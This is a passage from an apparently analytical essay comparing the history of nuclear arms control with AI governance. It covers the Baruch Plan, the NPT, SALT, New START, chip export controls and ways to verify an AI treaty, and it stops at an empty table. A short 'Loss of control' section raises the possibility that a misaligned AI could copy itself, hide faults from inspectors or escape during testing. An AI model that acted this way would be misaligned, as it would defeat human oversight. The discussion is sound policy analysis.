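Distrust between the United States and the Soviet Union is the most common explanation for why nuclear control took so long, but it cannot be the whole explanation. The two governments were quarrelling over Poland, Romania, Germany and Iran, and the discovery of a Soviet spy ring early in 1946 alarmed the American public. Yet they signed important treaties in the 1960s and 1970s without trusting each other much more than before.

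The American monopoly was a more specific obstacle. Two equal powers could have given up the same thing on the same day, but in 1946 only the United States had bombs, so any sequence of steps would have left one side exposed. The United States was also relying on the bomb to deter a Soviet invasion of Europe while American troops went home, and it expected its lead to last. To Soviet leaders, the Baruch Plan looked like a way to make that lead permanent. Hatz reports that Boudreaux and colleagues, in a 2025 study, give this as the reason the Soviet Union refused the plan.

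Inspection was also an obstacle, because inspectors who saw enough of the Soviet Union to reassure Washington would also have seen what to bomb. In the game described earlier, inspectors needed a better than one-in-three chance of catching a cheat in time, and mutual restraint was worth 2 points more to each side than a race. If inspections that reliable also exposed military secrets worth more than 2 points, no deal would be possible, even between governments that both preferred restraint. Zaidi and Dafoe doubt that any monitoring scheme in 1946 could have satisfied the Americans without seeming a mortal threat to the Soviet Union.

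Secrecy inside the American government also made nuclear control harder to negotiate, because hardly anyone involved knew how many bombs existed or how long the American monopoly would last. Truman did not know the size of his own stockpile. A war plan of January 1946 assumed 196 bombs, when the real number was about seven. Much of the public believed in a single "atomic secret" that spies could steal and Congress could protect, though scientists kept explaining that no such secret existed.

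Domestic politics also hurt the plan for international control. In the same months, Congress was fighting over whether soldiers or civilians should run atomic energy at home. Scientists who might have improved the international plan spent their time on that dispute, and the parties divided over international control in much the same way as they had over domestic control. Truman had appointed Baruch as a concession to Congress and soon regretted it.

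Stalin was probably determined to have a bomb whatever the Americans offered, in which case none of this would have mattered. He ordered a crash programme in August 1945. Forty years later the diplomat Andrei Gromyko wrote that he was certain Stalin "would not have given up the creation of his own atomic bomb". His recollection is not strong evidence by itself, but it fits the cables and Stalin's known hostility to foreign inspectors. Zaidi and Dafoe conclude that clearer and better informed policymaking would probably not have produced an agreement. An agreement would have required something like Stalin's death in 1945, equal military strength, or leaders who were far more worried about an arms race.

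Starting early may not be enough to secure an agreement. Had Roosevelt taken Bohr's advice in 1944, the consultants would have had time to discover that denaturing did not work and to decide what to do with the bombs, and the offer would have reached Stalin before he committed himself to the crash programme. But more time for drafting would not have made the United States and the Soviet Union equal, or made Stalin welcome inspectors. The Franck committee was too optimistic, at least about Stalin, in thinking that only a lack of trust, and not a lack of desire, stood in the way of agreement.

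### Half a century of partial agreements

After 1946 governments stopped trying to solve the whole problem at once. The table lists the main steps that followed. The warhead totals are rounded global estimates, and the later ones depend on how retired weapons are counted. The table includes Israel from the late 1960s, although Israel has never confirmed that it has the bomb. The 1987 figure includes India, which had tested a device in 1974, and South Africa, which later dismantled its weapons.

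| Event | Date | Years after Hiroshima | Nuclear-armed states | Warheads |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First Soviet test | August 1949 | 4.1 | 2 | about 170 |
| IAEA founded | July 1957 | 12.0 | 3 | about 6,000 |
| Hotline agreement | June 1963 | 17.9 | 4 | about 33,000 |
| Partial Test Ban Treaty signed | August 1963 | 18.0 | 4 | about 33,000 |
| NPT signed | July 1968 | 22.9 | 6 | about 39,000 |
| NPT in force | March 1970 | 24.6 | 6 | about 38,000 |
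| SALT I signed | May 1972 | 26.8 | 6 | about 41,000 |
| INF Treaty signed | December 1987 | 42.3 | 8 | more than 60,000 |
| IAEA Additional Protocol approved | May 1997 | 51.8 | 8 | roughly 30,000 |
| New START expired | February 2026 | 80.5 | 9 | about 12,000 |

Between the first Soviet test and the hotline, the world's stock of warheads grew almost two hundredfold. The delay also made complete abolition much harder to check, so diplomats turned to smaller measures. In 1946 there were at most about ten bombs, and an authority could have counted them all. By May 1955 the Soviet government itself acknowledged that a country could hide atomic weapons from any inspectors, because nobody could account for all the material that factories had already produced.

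The IAEA was the first of these. President Eisenhower proposed it in December 1953, nine months after Stalin's death, and it was founded three and a half years later. It owned no mines and held no monopoly. Countries joined largely because it offered help with reactors and fuel, and its inspections were modest for years. Signore Galilei's blog post *The failed plan to centralize the world's nukes* (2026) calls such steps "partial measures" and suggests that limited, targeted enforcement may be far more feasible than a monopoly. The Baruch Plan failed, but the Los Alamos laboratory, which built the first atomic bombs, sees a legacy of it in today's nuclear safeguards.

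The United States and the Soviet Union negotiated the NPT because both wanted to stop other countries from getting nuclear weapons. France tested a bomb in 1960 and China in 1964, and President Kennedy warned in 1963 that 15 to 25 nations might have the weapon in the 1970s. The Soviet Union particularly feared a West German bomb. Ireland had suggested a treaty in 1958, but serious negotiation began only in 1965 and sped up after the United States dropped a plan to share nuclear weapons with its allies in a joint fleet. The superpowers presented identical drafts in August 1967, and the treaty was ready for signature in July 1968. According to Hatz's summary, Boudreaux argues that this became possible only once each superpower could destroy the other. It also helped that the superpowers had the fewest obligations under the treaty they wrote, since they kept their weapons. France and China did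 not join until 1992.

SALT I, the first agreement to limit American and Soviet missiles, became possible only when the two arsenals were closer to equal. By the end of the 1960s the Soviet Union had about as many land-based long-range missiles as the United States, so a freeze would no longer make it permanently inferior. Spy satellites could also count missile silos from orbit, which removed the dispute over on-site inspectors that had helped to defeat the 1946 talks. Negotiations took two and a half years.

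But the agreement limited only what satellites could see. Satellites could count silos and submarines but not the warheads inside a missile, and both countries went on to fit several warheads to each missile. In *Cold War to Code War*, ControlAI, a group that campaigns for limits on AI, makes the fair point that the SALT treaties did not cut arsenals much but prepared the way for later treaties that did. In 1972 Congress was still hoping to learn from the Baruch Plan's failure. That year the House Foreign Affairs Committee published a study of the plan, *The Baruch Plan*, with an introduction recommending it to a country preparing for the next round of SALT.

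The INF Treaty of 1987 was the first to abolish a whole class of nuclear missiles. Talks on intermediate-range missiles began in 1981 and broke down in 1983, when American missiles arrived in Europe. The treaty owed a great deal to Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985 and accepted the sort of on-site inspection that Soviet leaders had resisted for four decades. The United States and the Soviet Union destroyed almost 2,700 missiles under the treaty by 1991. It lasted until 2019, when the United States withdrew, accusing Russia of a violation.

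In 1991 IAEA inspectors discovered that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme while under safeguards. Governments then took six years to agree on a remedy, the Additional Protocol, which lets inspectors look for activities a country has not declared. Each country can decide whether to accept the protocol.

### The agreements that came quickly

Twenty-three years passed between Hiroshima and the signing of the NPT, but serious negotiations took only about three of them. For most of the remaining time, the countries whose support the treaty needed did not want it enough to negotiate seriously.

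A crisis can lead governments to agree quickly. During the Cuban missile crisis of October 1962, a message between Kennedy and Khrushchev could take half a day to arrive. Eight months later, the American and Soviet governments agreed to set up a hotline. In July 1963, American, British and Soviet negotiators met in Moscow and settled the text of the Partial Test Ban Treaty in ten days. It entered into force that October, less than a year after the crisis.

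Those ten days of negotiation followed five years of talks that began in 1958, during which scientists from both sides studied how to detect explosions. The talks had stalled over underground tests, which were hard to tell from earthquakes without visiting the site. The Americans wanted at least seven inspections a year, and the Soviet Union offered no more than three. The negotiators reached agreement quickly by leaving out underground tests and banning those in the air, in space and under water, which other countries could detect from a distance. The radioactive fallout that had frightened the public declined. But the arms race continued with underground tests, and both superpowers carried out more tests after the treaty than before it. A treaty banning all tests was not ready for signature until 1996, and it has never entered into force.

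Governments acted even faster after Chernobyl. The reactor exploded on 26 April 1986, and other countries learned of it two days later, when a Swedish power station detected the fallout. On 26 September, five months after the accident, governments adopted a convention requiring countries to give early notice of nuclear accidents that could affect their neighbours. It took effect about a month later. They also adopted a second convention, on emergency help, the same day as the first.

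Governments could move quickly because they already had an organisation in which to negotiate, and the IAEA had published guidelines on the same subject the year before. The notification convention also required little of them. Reporting an accident causes a government some embarrassment, but it does not mean giving up weapons or territory. Governments took until 1994 to agree on binding rules for reactor safety, which would cost money and invite criticism of national policy. Even then, the resulting convention relied on countries reviewing one another's reports and had no penalties.

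Some of the quickest treaties banned things nobody yet had. Twelve countries, including the United States and the Soviet Union, signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 after a conference of about six weeks. It bans military bases and nuclear explosions there, and lets each of those countries inspect any station at any time. In 1966, governments took about six months to agree on the Outer Space Treaty, which forbids nuclear weapons in orbit. These are encouraging precedents for banning something in advance, but both superpowers were giving up options they did not much value, whereas in 1946 Stalin was asked to give up a weapon he badly wanted.

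Supporters of informal arrangements also have a good example. In September 1991, with the Soviet Union falling apart, President George H. W. Bush announced that the United States would withdraw most of its short-range nuclear weapons. Gorbachev made matching promises eight days later. The two sides took thousands of warheads out of service without a treaty, almost certainly faster than a treaty could have. But there were no inspectors, and American officials later complained that they could not tell whether Russia had kept its promises.

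The practical lesson of the fast cases for anyone drafting an AI treaty is to have the text and the technical work ready before a crisis, as the MIRI researchers say they are doing. The record also suggests that a treaty made in a crisis is likely to be partial, because governments in a hurry signed the provisions that required little of them or were easy to check, and left out the rest.

### After New START

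Nuclear control has recently weakened. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range warheads each. It took only about a year to negotiate because it built on two decades of earlier treaties and inspections. When it expired on 5 February 2026, the two countries had no agreed limit on these weapons for the first time in decades. *(Just Like) New START is Over* (Lewis and Stein, 2026) noted this at the time and mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the governments talked.

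The United States and Russia talked little during the six months. President Putin had offered to keep respecting the treaty's main limits, but President Trump declined (Arms Control Association, *A New START, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?*, 2026). Washington wanted a better agreement that included China. In early August a source told the Russian newspaper Kommersant that there was no dialogue at all (*Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего*, 2026). In September the Kremlin's spokesman said talks should have begun "yesterday", because a successor to the treaty would need long and meticulous negotiation (DeCamp, *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started 'Yesterday'*, 2026).

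On 19 November Trump, Putin and Xi Jinping met in Shenzhen and announced a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Arms Control Association's *China, Russia, U.S. to Discuss Nuclear Risk Reduction* (2026) calls the three-way meeting unprecedented but says the joint statement contains no steps towards limiting arsenals. There is no timetable, and Putin said the statement would not force countries to comply, according to Reuters' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026). The NPT's five nuclear-weapon states have held a similar dialogue since 2010, without tangible results.

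China is reluctant to accept limits, as the Soviet Union was in the 1960s. The Soviet Union agreed to a freeze on missiles only after it had caught up with the United States. AP's *Trump, Xi and Putin hold rare 3-way talks on nuclear risks* (2026) reports that China has more than 600 warheads, against more than 5,000 each for the United States and Russia, and that it has less motivation to accept limits. Trump says the Chinese have asked whether the United States would cut 2,000 weapons in return for a halt to their build-up, and Xi's statement before the summit left out China's usual demand that the United States and Russia make deep cuts first. That could be the start of a bargain, though an omission from a statement is weak evidence.

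### Failure, late success or luck

Some people see this history as a failure because control did not arrive before the danger did. The one plan that would have prevented the arms race collapsed within a year. Governments then built tens of thousands of warheads, and the number kept rising for more than fifteen years after the NPT took effect, even though the treaty commits its parties to pursue disarmament. Nine more countries got the bomb after the United States, North Korea most recently, and only South Africa has given up weapons it built itself. The last limit on the two largest arsenals has now ended.

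Others think nuclear control came late but worked. Kennedy feared there could be as many as 25 nuclear powers in the 1970s, and half a century later there are nine. Almost every other country has promised under the NPT never to join them. South Africa gave up its nuclear weapons, and Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine sent the Soviet ones on their territory to Russia. The world has about a fifth as many warheads as it did at the peak in the 1980s. Treaties do not explain all of this. American protection gave Germany and Japan less reason to want a bomb, and the largest cuts came with the end of the Cold War. But the inspections gave countries some assurance that their neighbours were also holding back, and without any rules there would probably be more than nine nuclear powers today.

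International controls probably did help limit the spread of nuclear weapons after 1970. The case that they prevented nuclear war is weaker, because the world also avoided one in the eighteen years before the 1963 test ban, when there were hardly any controls. Fear of retaliation may have kept the peace, and so may luck. In October 1962 American ships dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine carrying a nuclear torpedo, and by some accounts an officer named Vasily Arkhipov talked the captain out of firing it. In 1983 another Soviet officer, Stanislav Petrov, correctly judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. Sceptics reply that such stories rest on a few people's memories, and that other safeguards might have prevented war if these men had chosen differently.

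Eighty-one years without nuclear war are only modest evidence that the risk was low. If the chance of nuclear war had been 1% every year, the world would still have had about a 44% chance of avoiding one for that long. At 0.1% a year, the chance would have been about 92%, only about twice as high. The difference between these rates matters a great deal for judging the delay in establishing control. The eighteen years before the test ban carried a risk of less than 2% at the lower rate but about one in six at the higher rate, however well the later treaties worked.

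## Where the nuclear analogy holds and where it fails

Nuclear history can guide AI policy only as far as the two technologies, or the governments competing over them, resemble each other. People use the comparison to argue both for racing to build advanced AI and for restraining it. In 2024 a commission that advises the US Congress on China recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" to race for advanced AI, while others wanted an AI equivalent of the IAEA to restrain the technology. Gibbons (2026) mentions both proposals in *The Manhattan Project Mindset* and thinks the bomb has become the dominant analogy for AI, ahead of dozens of others, including electricity and contact with extraterrestrials.

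Hatz found the 43 works in the review by searching academic databases and the web for English-language articles, preprints and policy reports, and following up their references. Hatz included works that were mainly about AI risks or governance, drew explicitly on the nuclear record and made recommendations, but excluded those that discussed the analogy without examining a nuclear case or theory in enough depth. These criteria favour writers who had already found something to learn from nuclear history, so the sample cannot show how good the comparison is.

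The works deal with four problems: the early years of a powerful technology, strategy between rival states, international institutions and agreements, and safety regulation within countries. Hatz finds the work on domestic regulation quite optimistic. Nuclear liability law, for example, often makes a plant's operator liable for accidents, caps that liability, and requires insurance or government backing. A similar arrangement might help with AI disasters too costly for any company to cover.

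Hatz's main finding is that the comparison can be useful even where AI and nuclear technology differ. It supplies warnings as well as concepts, such as deterrence, for describing rivalry precisely. For example, Soviet spies penetrated the Manhattan Project, and Ord concludes that ideas about powerful AI would leak too, so a leading team could not count on having time for safety work at the end. Finally, the comparison widens the range of policies people will discuss, since governments in 1946 seriously considered giving up their most powerful weapon to an international body. This last use deserves the least weight, because the 1946 plan failed even though governments took it seriously. The warnings deserve more weight, but only if the features that caused the nuclear outcome are also present in AI.

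### Chips, copies and everyday uses

Both technologies need a physical input that few countries can make: fissile material for nuclear weapons and advanced chips for AI. In *AI and the A-bomb*, Klyman and Piliero (2024) reject most of the analogy but accept this part. O'Keefe's *Chips for Peace* (2024) attributes more than 90% of the value of the chip supply chain to the United States and its democratic allies. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) base an approach to regulation on this concentration, because governments can count and withhold chips but not data or algorithms.

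*Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance* (Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, AI Frontiers, 2025) argues that chips are not comparable to uranium. Nobody can make a nuclear bomb without plutonium or highly enriched uranium, but an AI developer who cannot buy the best chips can smuggle them, wait for another country to make them, or find algorithms that need fewer. Chips are also harder to detect than nuclear material, since even tiny traces of it can reveal secret work (Afina and Lewis, *The nuclear governance model won't work for AI*, Chatham House, 2023).

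Physics fixes roughly how much material a bomb needs, and the IAEA uses a figure of 8 kilograms of plutonium, but there is no fixed amount of computation for a given AI capability. The MIRI draft uses an estimate that the computation needed falls to a third each year. At that rate, a model that takes 100,000 chips to train today would take about 400 of the same chips in five years. Controlling chips can therefore influence which country has the best AI for as long as the best AI needs the most chips, but it can only delay the spread of any particular dangerous ability.

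The nuclear analogy fails most clearly on how easily the technology can be copied. Soviet spies had detailed plans of the American plutonium bomb in 1945, but the Soviet Union took four more years to test one, largely because it had to make the plutonium. Someone who stole a frontier model's weights could run it the same day on rented chips. "All it takes is one person to leak the model," Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security said in CyberScoop's 2023 article *Does the world need an arms control treaty for AI?* Klyman and Piliero add that many models one generation behind the frontier are free to download, and that removing their safeguards is cheap.

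A thief would still need many chips to run thousands of copies of a stolen model, and the model would go out of date. But nuclear controls could survive the spread of knowledge because knowledge alone was not enough to make a bomb. They could also still work when a country built weapons and later gave them up. When South Africa dismantled its weapons, IAEA inspectors could check its account of its nuclear material. Nobody could similarly show that every copy of a model was gone, so AI controls have to take effect before training or keep the weights secure from the start.

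Critics also stress that AI is useful for almost everything. Horowitz and Kahn note that nuclear power provides less than a tenth of the world's energy, whereas AI has applications across the economy. According to Klyman and Piliero, no setting separates a peaceful AI system from a harmful one, and a model that helps chemists design drugs could also help a terrorist make a nerve agent.

Civilian and military nuclear technology are less separate than this suggests. The centrifuges that enrich uranium for power stations can also enrich it for bombs, and enriching it to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach bomb grade. Controls on frontier AI could also leave most AI alone. O'Keefe would exempt any model without capabilities that contribute to large-scale risks. AI's general usefulness raises the economic cost of control but doesn't make control impossible. A country can still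 have electricity without bomb-grade uranium, but accepting weaker AI may reduce its growth in every industry.

### Private builders and disputed dangers

Governments ran the early nuclear programmes, while companies lead in AI. Klyman and Piliero report that in 2023 companies built 51 notable machine learning models and governments built two. They infer that governments would struggle to enforce harsh restrictions because they have no monopoly on chips, talent or know-how. Gibbons sees one similarity in how few people make the decisions. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can release a model that might eventually harm millions.

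Private ownership is a smaller obstacle to a treaty than it looks. Inspectors already visit private chemical plants under the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the Outer Space Treaty makes states responsible for what their companies do in space. O'Keefe thinks an agreement would work best if private companies did most of the frontier work, because governments regulate companies more readily than they regulate themselves. That advantage could disappear if governments began building frontier AI or protecting companies they considered vital to national security.

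Afina and Lewis make a stronger objection about evidence. Hiroshima and Nagasaki showed what nuclear weapons do, and fear of nuclear war was a main reason for creating the IAEA and the NPT. In 2023, Afina and Lewis saw "no hard scientific evidence" that AI posed an existential risk, and thought such fears were drawing attention away from harms already happening. *Today's AI Threat*, from CISAC, Stanford University's centre for international security, compares the danger from AI to nuclear winter rather than to the immediate effects of a nuclear attack. It warns that equating AI and nuclear dangers could revive the all-or-nothing thinking that made the arms race so dangerous.

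The incidents of 2026 weaken the claim that loss of control is hypothetical, though breaking into a company's computers is far less serious than killing everyone. History also weakens the objection. The founders of the nuclear order were as unsure about the future of nuclear energy as policymakers now are about AI, according to RWTH Aachen's *Can Nuclear History Serve as a Laboratory*. The 1946 plan for international control failed within a year and a half of Hiroshima, even though nobody doubted what the bomb could do. A visible disaster would probably help AI negotiators, as Chernobyl helped with the rules on reporting accidents, but it would not remove the reasons for rivalry.

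### Deterrence and the RAND study

A few hundred nuclear warheads that can survive an attack deter an enemy about as well as several thousand, so a superpower could accept a limit without becoming much weaker. AI has no obvious point at which having more of it stops helping. Horowitz and Kahn argue in AI Frontiers that even the oldest kind of nuclear bomb transforms a country's position, whereas AI's value rises gradually with its performance. They concede that superintelligence might be different if it gave its creator a lasting advantage, but they consider the concept unproven.

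In *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), James Fearon doubts that even AI with human-level abilities in every area would end mutual nuclear vulnerability. If Fearon is right, the winner of an AI race would still have to fear the loser's missiles, and racing alone would be worth less than many treaty supporters assume. The argument would fail if AI could find hidden submarines or disable the systems used to order a launch. Hendrycks and co-authors have suggested a separate form of deterrence for AI, "Mutual Assured AI Malfunction", in which each country could sabotage the other's bid for dominance.

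In a 2025 study, *Insights from Nuclear History for AI Governance*, Boudreaux and three co-authors at the research organisation RAND use this history to ask what an agreement on AI would need. According to Hatz, they attribute the NPT's success, after the Baruch Plan's failure, to mutual vulnerability. Neither superpower could any longer expect to stay safe by staying ahead, and both had come to see an interest in keeping the bomb from everyone else. According to Asterisk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation*, the American defence secretary, Robert McNamara, had expected that eight more countries might have nuclear weapons by 1973, and that falling costs might then allow many others to acquire them.

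Boudreaux thinks a similar agreement on AI is unlikely until the major powers share an understanding of "AI stability" and of the benefits of collective restraint. By analogy with nuclear stability, AI stability would mean that neither country could gain by suddenly racing ahead, and that both knew it. In the game described earlier, this means lowering the value of racing alone from 4 to less than 3.

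One condition, rough parity between the rivals, is closer to being met than it was in 1946. The United States had a nuclear monopoly then, whereas the nearest Chinese AI company may be only months behind its American rivals. Klyman and Piliero wrote in 2024 that the United States and China had more than two-thirds of the world's computing power, so a deal between them would cover most of it. But the two governments have no shared idea of what a decisive lead would look like. Boudreaux warns that rivals will not consider a plan fair if it locks in one country's advantage. That warning applies to any American offer that combines cooperation on safety with tighter export controls, as IFP's and Amodei's do.

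Mutual vulnerability cannot fully explain the NPT. The superpowers could already do each other terrible damage by the early 1960s, yet they did not negotiate seriously until 1965. More importantly for AI, the NPT mainly restrained other countries while the superpowers kept building nuclear weapons.

An AI treaty closely modeled on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty would let the United States and China keep their frontier models and stop anyone else from making one. This would reduce misuse and the number of developers who could have an accident. It would do nothing about the race between the two leaders, which is what most treaty supporters fear. SALT I is a better precedent for limiting that race, because it limited the superpowers' own arsenals.

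### Loss of control

A nuclear weapon can go off by accident, and people can launch it because of a false alarm, but it has no goals and cannot copy itself to another computer or hide a fault from an inspector, as a misaligned AI system might. Modern War Institute's *An Algorithmic Loosening of the Atomic Screw* suggests that runaway AI could worry leaders even more than nuclear annihilation did in the Cold War. Deterrence would be of little use against such a system because it might not fear losing anything.

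The same difference could make cooperation easier. Stalin could build a bomb without worrying that it would turn on him. A government that believed it might lose control of its own AI would have a selfish reason to slow down, and would want its rival to be careful too. Klyman and Piliero write that the United States shared technology for permissive action links, locks that stop anyone from using a nuclear weapon without a code, with the Soviet Union. They quote Jason Matheny, a former White House official, who wants an equivalent for AI that each side would be glad for the other to have.

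Safety technology may be harder to share for AI than for nuclear weapons. Ding studied American attempts to cooperate on nuclear safety with the Soviet Union, Russia and China. According to Hatz's summary, the more complex technologies required close technical cooperation and a lot of trust, because each side risked exposing sensitive information. Sharing methods for aligning a frontier model could easily reveal how a company trains it. Investing in safety can also backfire. In a model of technology races by Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, it sometimes raises the overall risk because it encourages competitors to deploy immature systems sooner.

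Mutual nuclear vulnerability also rested on missiles that each superpower could count. The danger of losing control of advanced AI is partly a forecast, which a government can sincerely reject. If only Washington or only Beijing believed in the danger, that government would want to slow down while the other saw a chance to get ahead. Evidence that persuaded both would therefore help an agreement more than evidence that persuaded only one.

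### Access in return for inspection

The IAEA has always both promoted and policed nuclear technology, a dual mission that Law and Ho consider as a possible model for AI. Carl Robichaud, who works on nuclear risk at the foundation Longview Philanthropy, told CyberScoop that most states like the agency for this reason. "They're in it for the carrots," he said. These include help with radiotherapy and power stations, and they come with inspections.

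Scharre proposed a comparable exchange in the same article. Governments would control where advanced chips go, license the data centres that train powerful models and monitor who uses them. Countries that joined would get easier access to very capable models for peaceful purposes. Their scientists could use a model for research but not to make biological weapons. Access through an online service would let the supplier see how customers used the models.

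Robichaud doubted that AI needed such an arrangement. A country needs a lot of capital and expertise to build a nuclear power station, and an agency can help provide them. AI companies already sell their products around the world, and ChatGPT reached 100 million users within months, so Robichaud saw no clear market failure for an agency to fix. The objection is correct about ordinary AI, because countries have little reason to accept inspectors in return for something they can already buy. It is weaker for things the market may not supply, such as large numbers of advanced chips, or the best models if companies begin keeping them for internal use.

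O'Keefe's plan relies on those scarcer goods. Its members would make three commitments:

- They would regulate frontier AI at home, to common standards aimed at catastrophic risks.
- Those that gained most from AI would share the benefits, for example through cheap access to models, computing capacity or cash.
- They would stop countries outside the agreement from undercutting it, mainly by controlling exports of chips and cloud computing.

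The benefits would compensate countries for the restrictions, and the export controls would make membership worth having. A member that broke the rules could lose access to frontier hardware and software. Under O'Keefe's proposal, each government would write its own laws, and experts and other members would check them, since few states would accept an international body that regulated their companies directly.

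The main danger O'Keefe identifies is that a country might take the benefits and then leave. This happened with nuclear technology in 1974, when India tested a device made with plutonium from a reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful purposes. Chips are in one respect riskier to supply than reactor fuel, because a supplier can refuse the next load of fuel, but a chip keeps working for years. An online service is safer because the supplier can cut it off at once. But the safer a benefit is for the supplier, the more it makes the recipient dependent, which may put off governments that want control of their own AI. O'Keefe admits that some poorer countries already feel let down by the IAEA's benefit programmes, and that China could offer technology with fewer conditions.

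American export policy offers a partial test. President Biden's "diffusion rule" would have sorted countries into tiers with different access to advanced chips. When the Trump administration was preparing to replace it, the Carnegie Endowment (2025) recommended keeping some form of tiers, acting against smuggling to China and using chips to make deals with undecided countries. CNAS (2025), the think tank where Scharre works, favoured helping Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates build secure data centres, with conditions attached. It also suggested offering other countries useful AI applications so that they would need less frontier computing power of their own.

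These policies suggest that countries that cannot make their own chips will make promises in exchange for a supply. That offer is much less attractive to China, which is building its own chip industry and has the most reason to regard American supplies as unreliable. The IAEA's bargain had a similar limit. It gave many countries a reason to accept inspection, but nobody expected help with nuclear power stations to persuade the United States or the Soviet Union to give up nuclear weapons.

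### Lessons about technology and about rivals

The critics are most convincing on technology. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *AI Governance* (2026), rules designed for other dangerous technologies do not fit AI because it combines rapid growth in capability, uses in almost every field and nearly free copying. Afina and Lewis would instead borrow staged releases and strict audits from drug regulation and create an international body to gather evidence. Horowitz and Kahn prefer standards organisations and the regulators that already oversee banks, products and weapons. They argue that pursuing an IAEA for AI takes effort away from more practical work.

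Klyman and Piliero would limit what governments do with AI more than who has it. They cite the agreement in which the American and Soviet navies promised to avoid dangerous manoeuvres at sea. It restricted behaviour, not ship design, so it could last as technology changed. They also cite a 2015 promise by Presidents Obama and Xi not to steal intellectual property through cyberattacks. That example is weaker, because by 2018 American officials were accusing China of breaking the promise.

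These alternatives would suit many of the harms from AI, but they protect less against loss of control. A rule that applies when a company releases a product may come too late if the system can escape during testing, and a promise between governments does not bind a system acting on its own. Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, sensibly suggests that nuclear-style rules may suit AI that threatens broad harm, takes substantial resources to acquire and depends on physical assets that governments can monitor. Training a frontier model meets the last two conditions today, and the main dispute about danger is whether it meets the first. A small model that anyone can download does not need comparable resources, so if such a model were dangerous, Vermeer would look to the rules for genetic engineering instead.

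Lessons about rivalry transfer better because they depend on how governments behave more than on what they are trying to control. Several are discouraging. Robert Trager, a political scientist who studies AI governance, told CyberScoop that major powers have never agreed to limit the development of a technology they considered very important to their security and could not replace. Williams (2026) makes a similar point in *Disarmament by Replacement*, that states have often given up existing weapons they no longer needed but almost never ones they still valued. The 1972 treaty limiting missile defences is perhaps the nearest exception to Trager's rule, but neither superpower had a defence that worked well.

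Other political lessons are more useful to negotiators. Zaidi and Dafoe argue that secrecy can badly damage a government's own deliberations and the trust it needs from others, which applies to hidden AI projects as much as it did to the bomb. In *Trust, but P(verify)*, Panda (2026) recommends doing the technical work now, even if a political opening seems unlikely. The podcast discussion *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy* (LaRoche and Panda, 2026) puts national rules first, on the grounds that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent than designing an international framework. This view has some support from 1946, when an American quarrel over domestic control distracted scientists from the international plan.

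Nuclear diplomacy has moved away from the conditions that produced the NPT. The treaty's 2026 review conference was the third in a row to end without consensus. Perry World House's *Emerging Technology Pathways to Risk Reduction and the Global Nuclear Landscape* (2026) doubts that governments can rebuild the treaties of the superpower era in a world with three nuclear "peers". Frontier AI still has only two leading countries, so an agreement on it might need fewer parties than the next nuclear agreement.

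## Whether compliance could be verified

If the United States and China agreed to limit frontier AI, each would want evidence that the other was complying. For SALT I, most of that kind of evidence came from satellite images, which were used to count missile silos. Satellites can also photograph data centres, but the images don't show whether the chips inside are training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. Verifying an AI agreement would therefore require much more access to buildings, machines and staff than verifying the first missile treaties did.

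### From declarations to inspections

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe how such a system might work, using earlier research and 18 interviews with experts. Each party would begin by declaring the large collections of AI chips on its territory and what their owners use them for. Inspectors would then have four questions to answer:

- Did the chips really do the work that the party declared?
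- Did that work comply with the rules?
- Did the declared data centres also do anything that the party left out?
- Does the party have other large collections of chips that it never declared?

Anyone trying to cheat needs to deceive inspectors on only one of these questions, so the verification system is about as good as its weakest part. Perfect monitoring of known data centres would be of little use if inspectors could not find unknown ones.

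Counting chips is the simplest task. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) proposes tracking chips more than buildings, because developers can increasingly spread one training run over several sites, and a modest data centre is hard to recognise from outside. Scher later co-wrote the MIRI draft. Owners would enter their chips in a registry. Inspectors would check the identity of a random sample of chips at each site and install cameras to confirm that nobody removed chips afterwards.

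Arms control treaties have allowed this much access before. Under START I, inspectors stayed around the clock at some of the other side's facilities and checked every vehicle big enough to carry a restricted item (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024, *Verification methods for international AI agreements*). The Chemical Weapons Convention lets one member demand a short-notice inspection of another, which cannot refuse. But chips are much easier to carry than missiles, so camera monitoring and exit checks at a data centre would have to be stricter.

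New chips are easier to track than old ones. Fewer than 20 plants make the most advanced AI chips, and inspectors could record each batch as it left the factory. But millions of chips were already in use before anyone proposed a registry. The Plan A estimate that inspectors could find 98.5% of them is untested, because no government has tried to find them.

Learning what the chips are doing is harder. One method is for the operator to keep a record of each job and for inspectors to rerun randomly chosen parts of it in a separate data centre that both sides trust. If the results match, the operator probably did what it declared. Inspectors could also measure electricity use. If a site's chips consumed far more power than the declared jobs needed, the operator would have to explain the difference. Both methods need more research before they could work against a government determined to deceive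 inspectors.

Scher and Thiergart also suggest a method that requires no access to code. Training a large model requires thousands of chips to exchange huge amounts of data, whereas a small group of chips can answer text questions while exchanging little data with the rest. An operator could therefore divide a data centre into groups of, for example, 128 chips, with fast connections inside each group and slow ones between groups. The site could still serve customers but would train large models very inefficiently. This is one of the more promising ideas because inspectors could check it with cameras and visits. It might also hamper lawful services that handle images or video, and it would become less effective if researchers found ways to train with less communication between chips.

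Inspectors would rely heavily on people involved in AI projects to find undeclared chips. OpenAI's paper on GPT-4 listed 287 contributors and Google's on Gemini listed 1,254, and neither count includes everyone who built the data centres. A whistleblower programme could offer these people anonymity, rewards and regular meetings with inspectors. Interviews might expose inconsistent stories. National intelligence agencies would also search for undeclared chips, and the IAEA has often learned of nuclear violations from them.

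### Six layers, and how ready they are

Baker and colleagues sort these methods into six "layers", each of which could in principle be used by itself to answer all four questions. The table's time estimates come from Scher and Thiergart.

| Layer | How it would work | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
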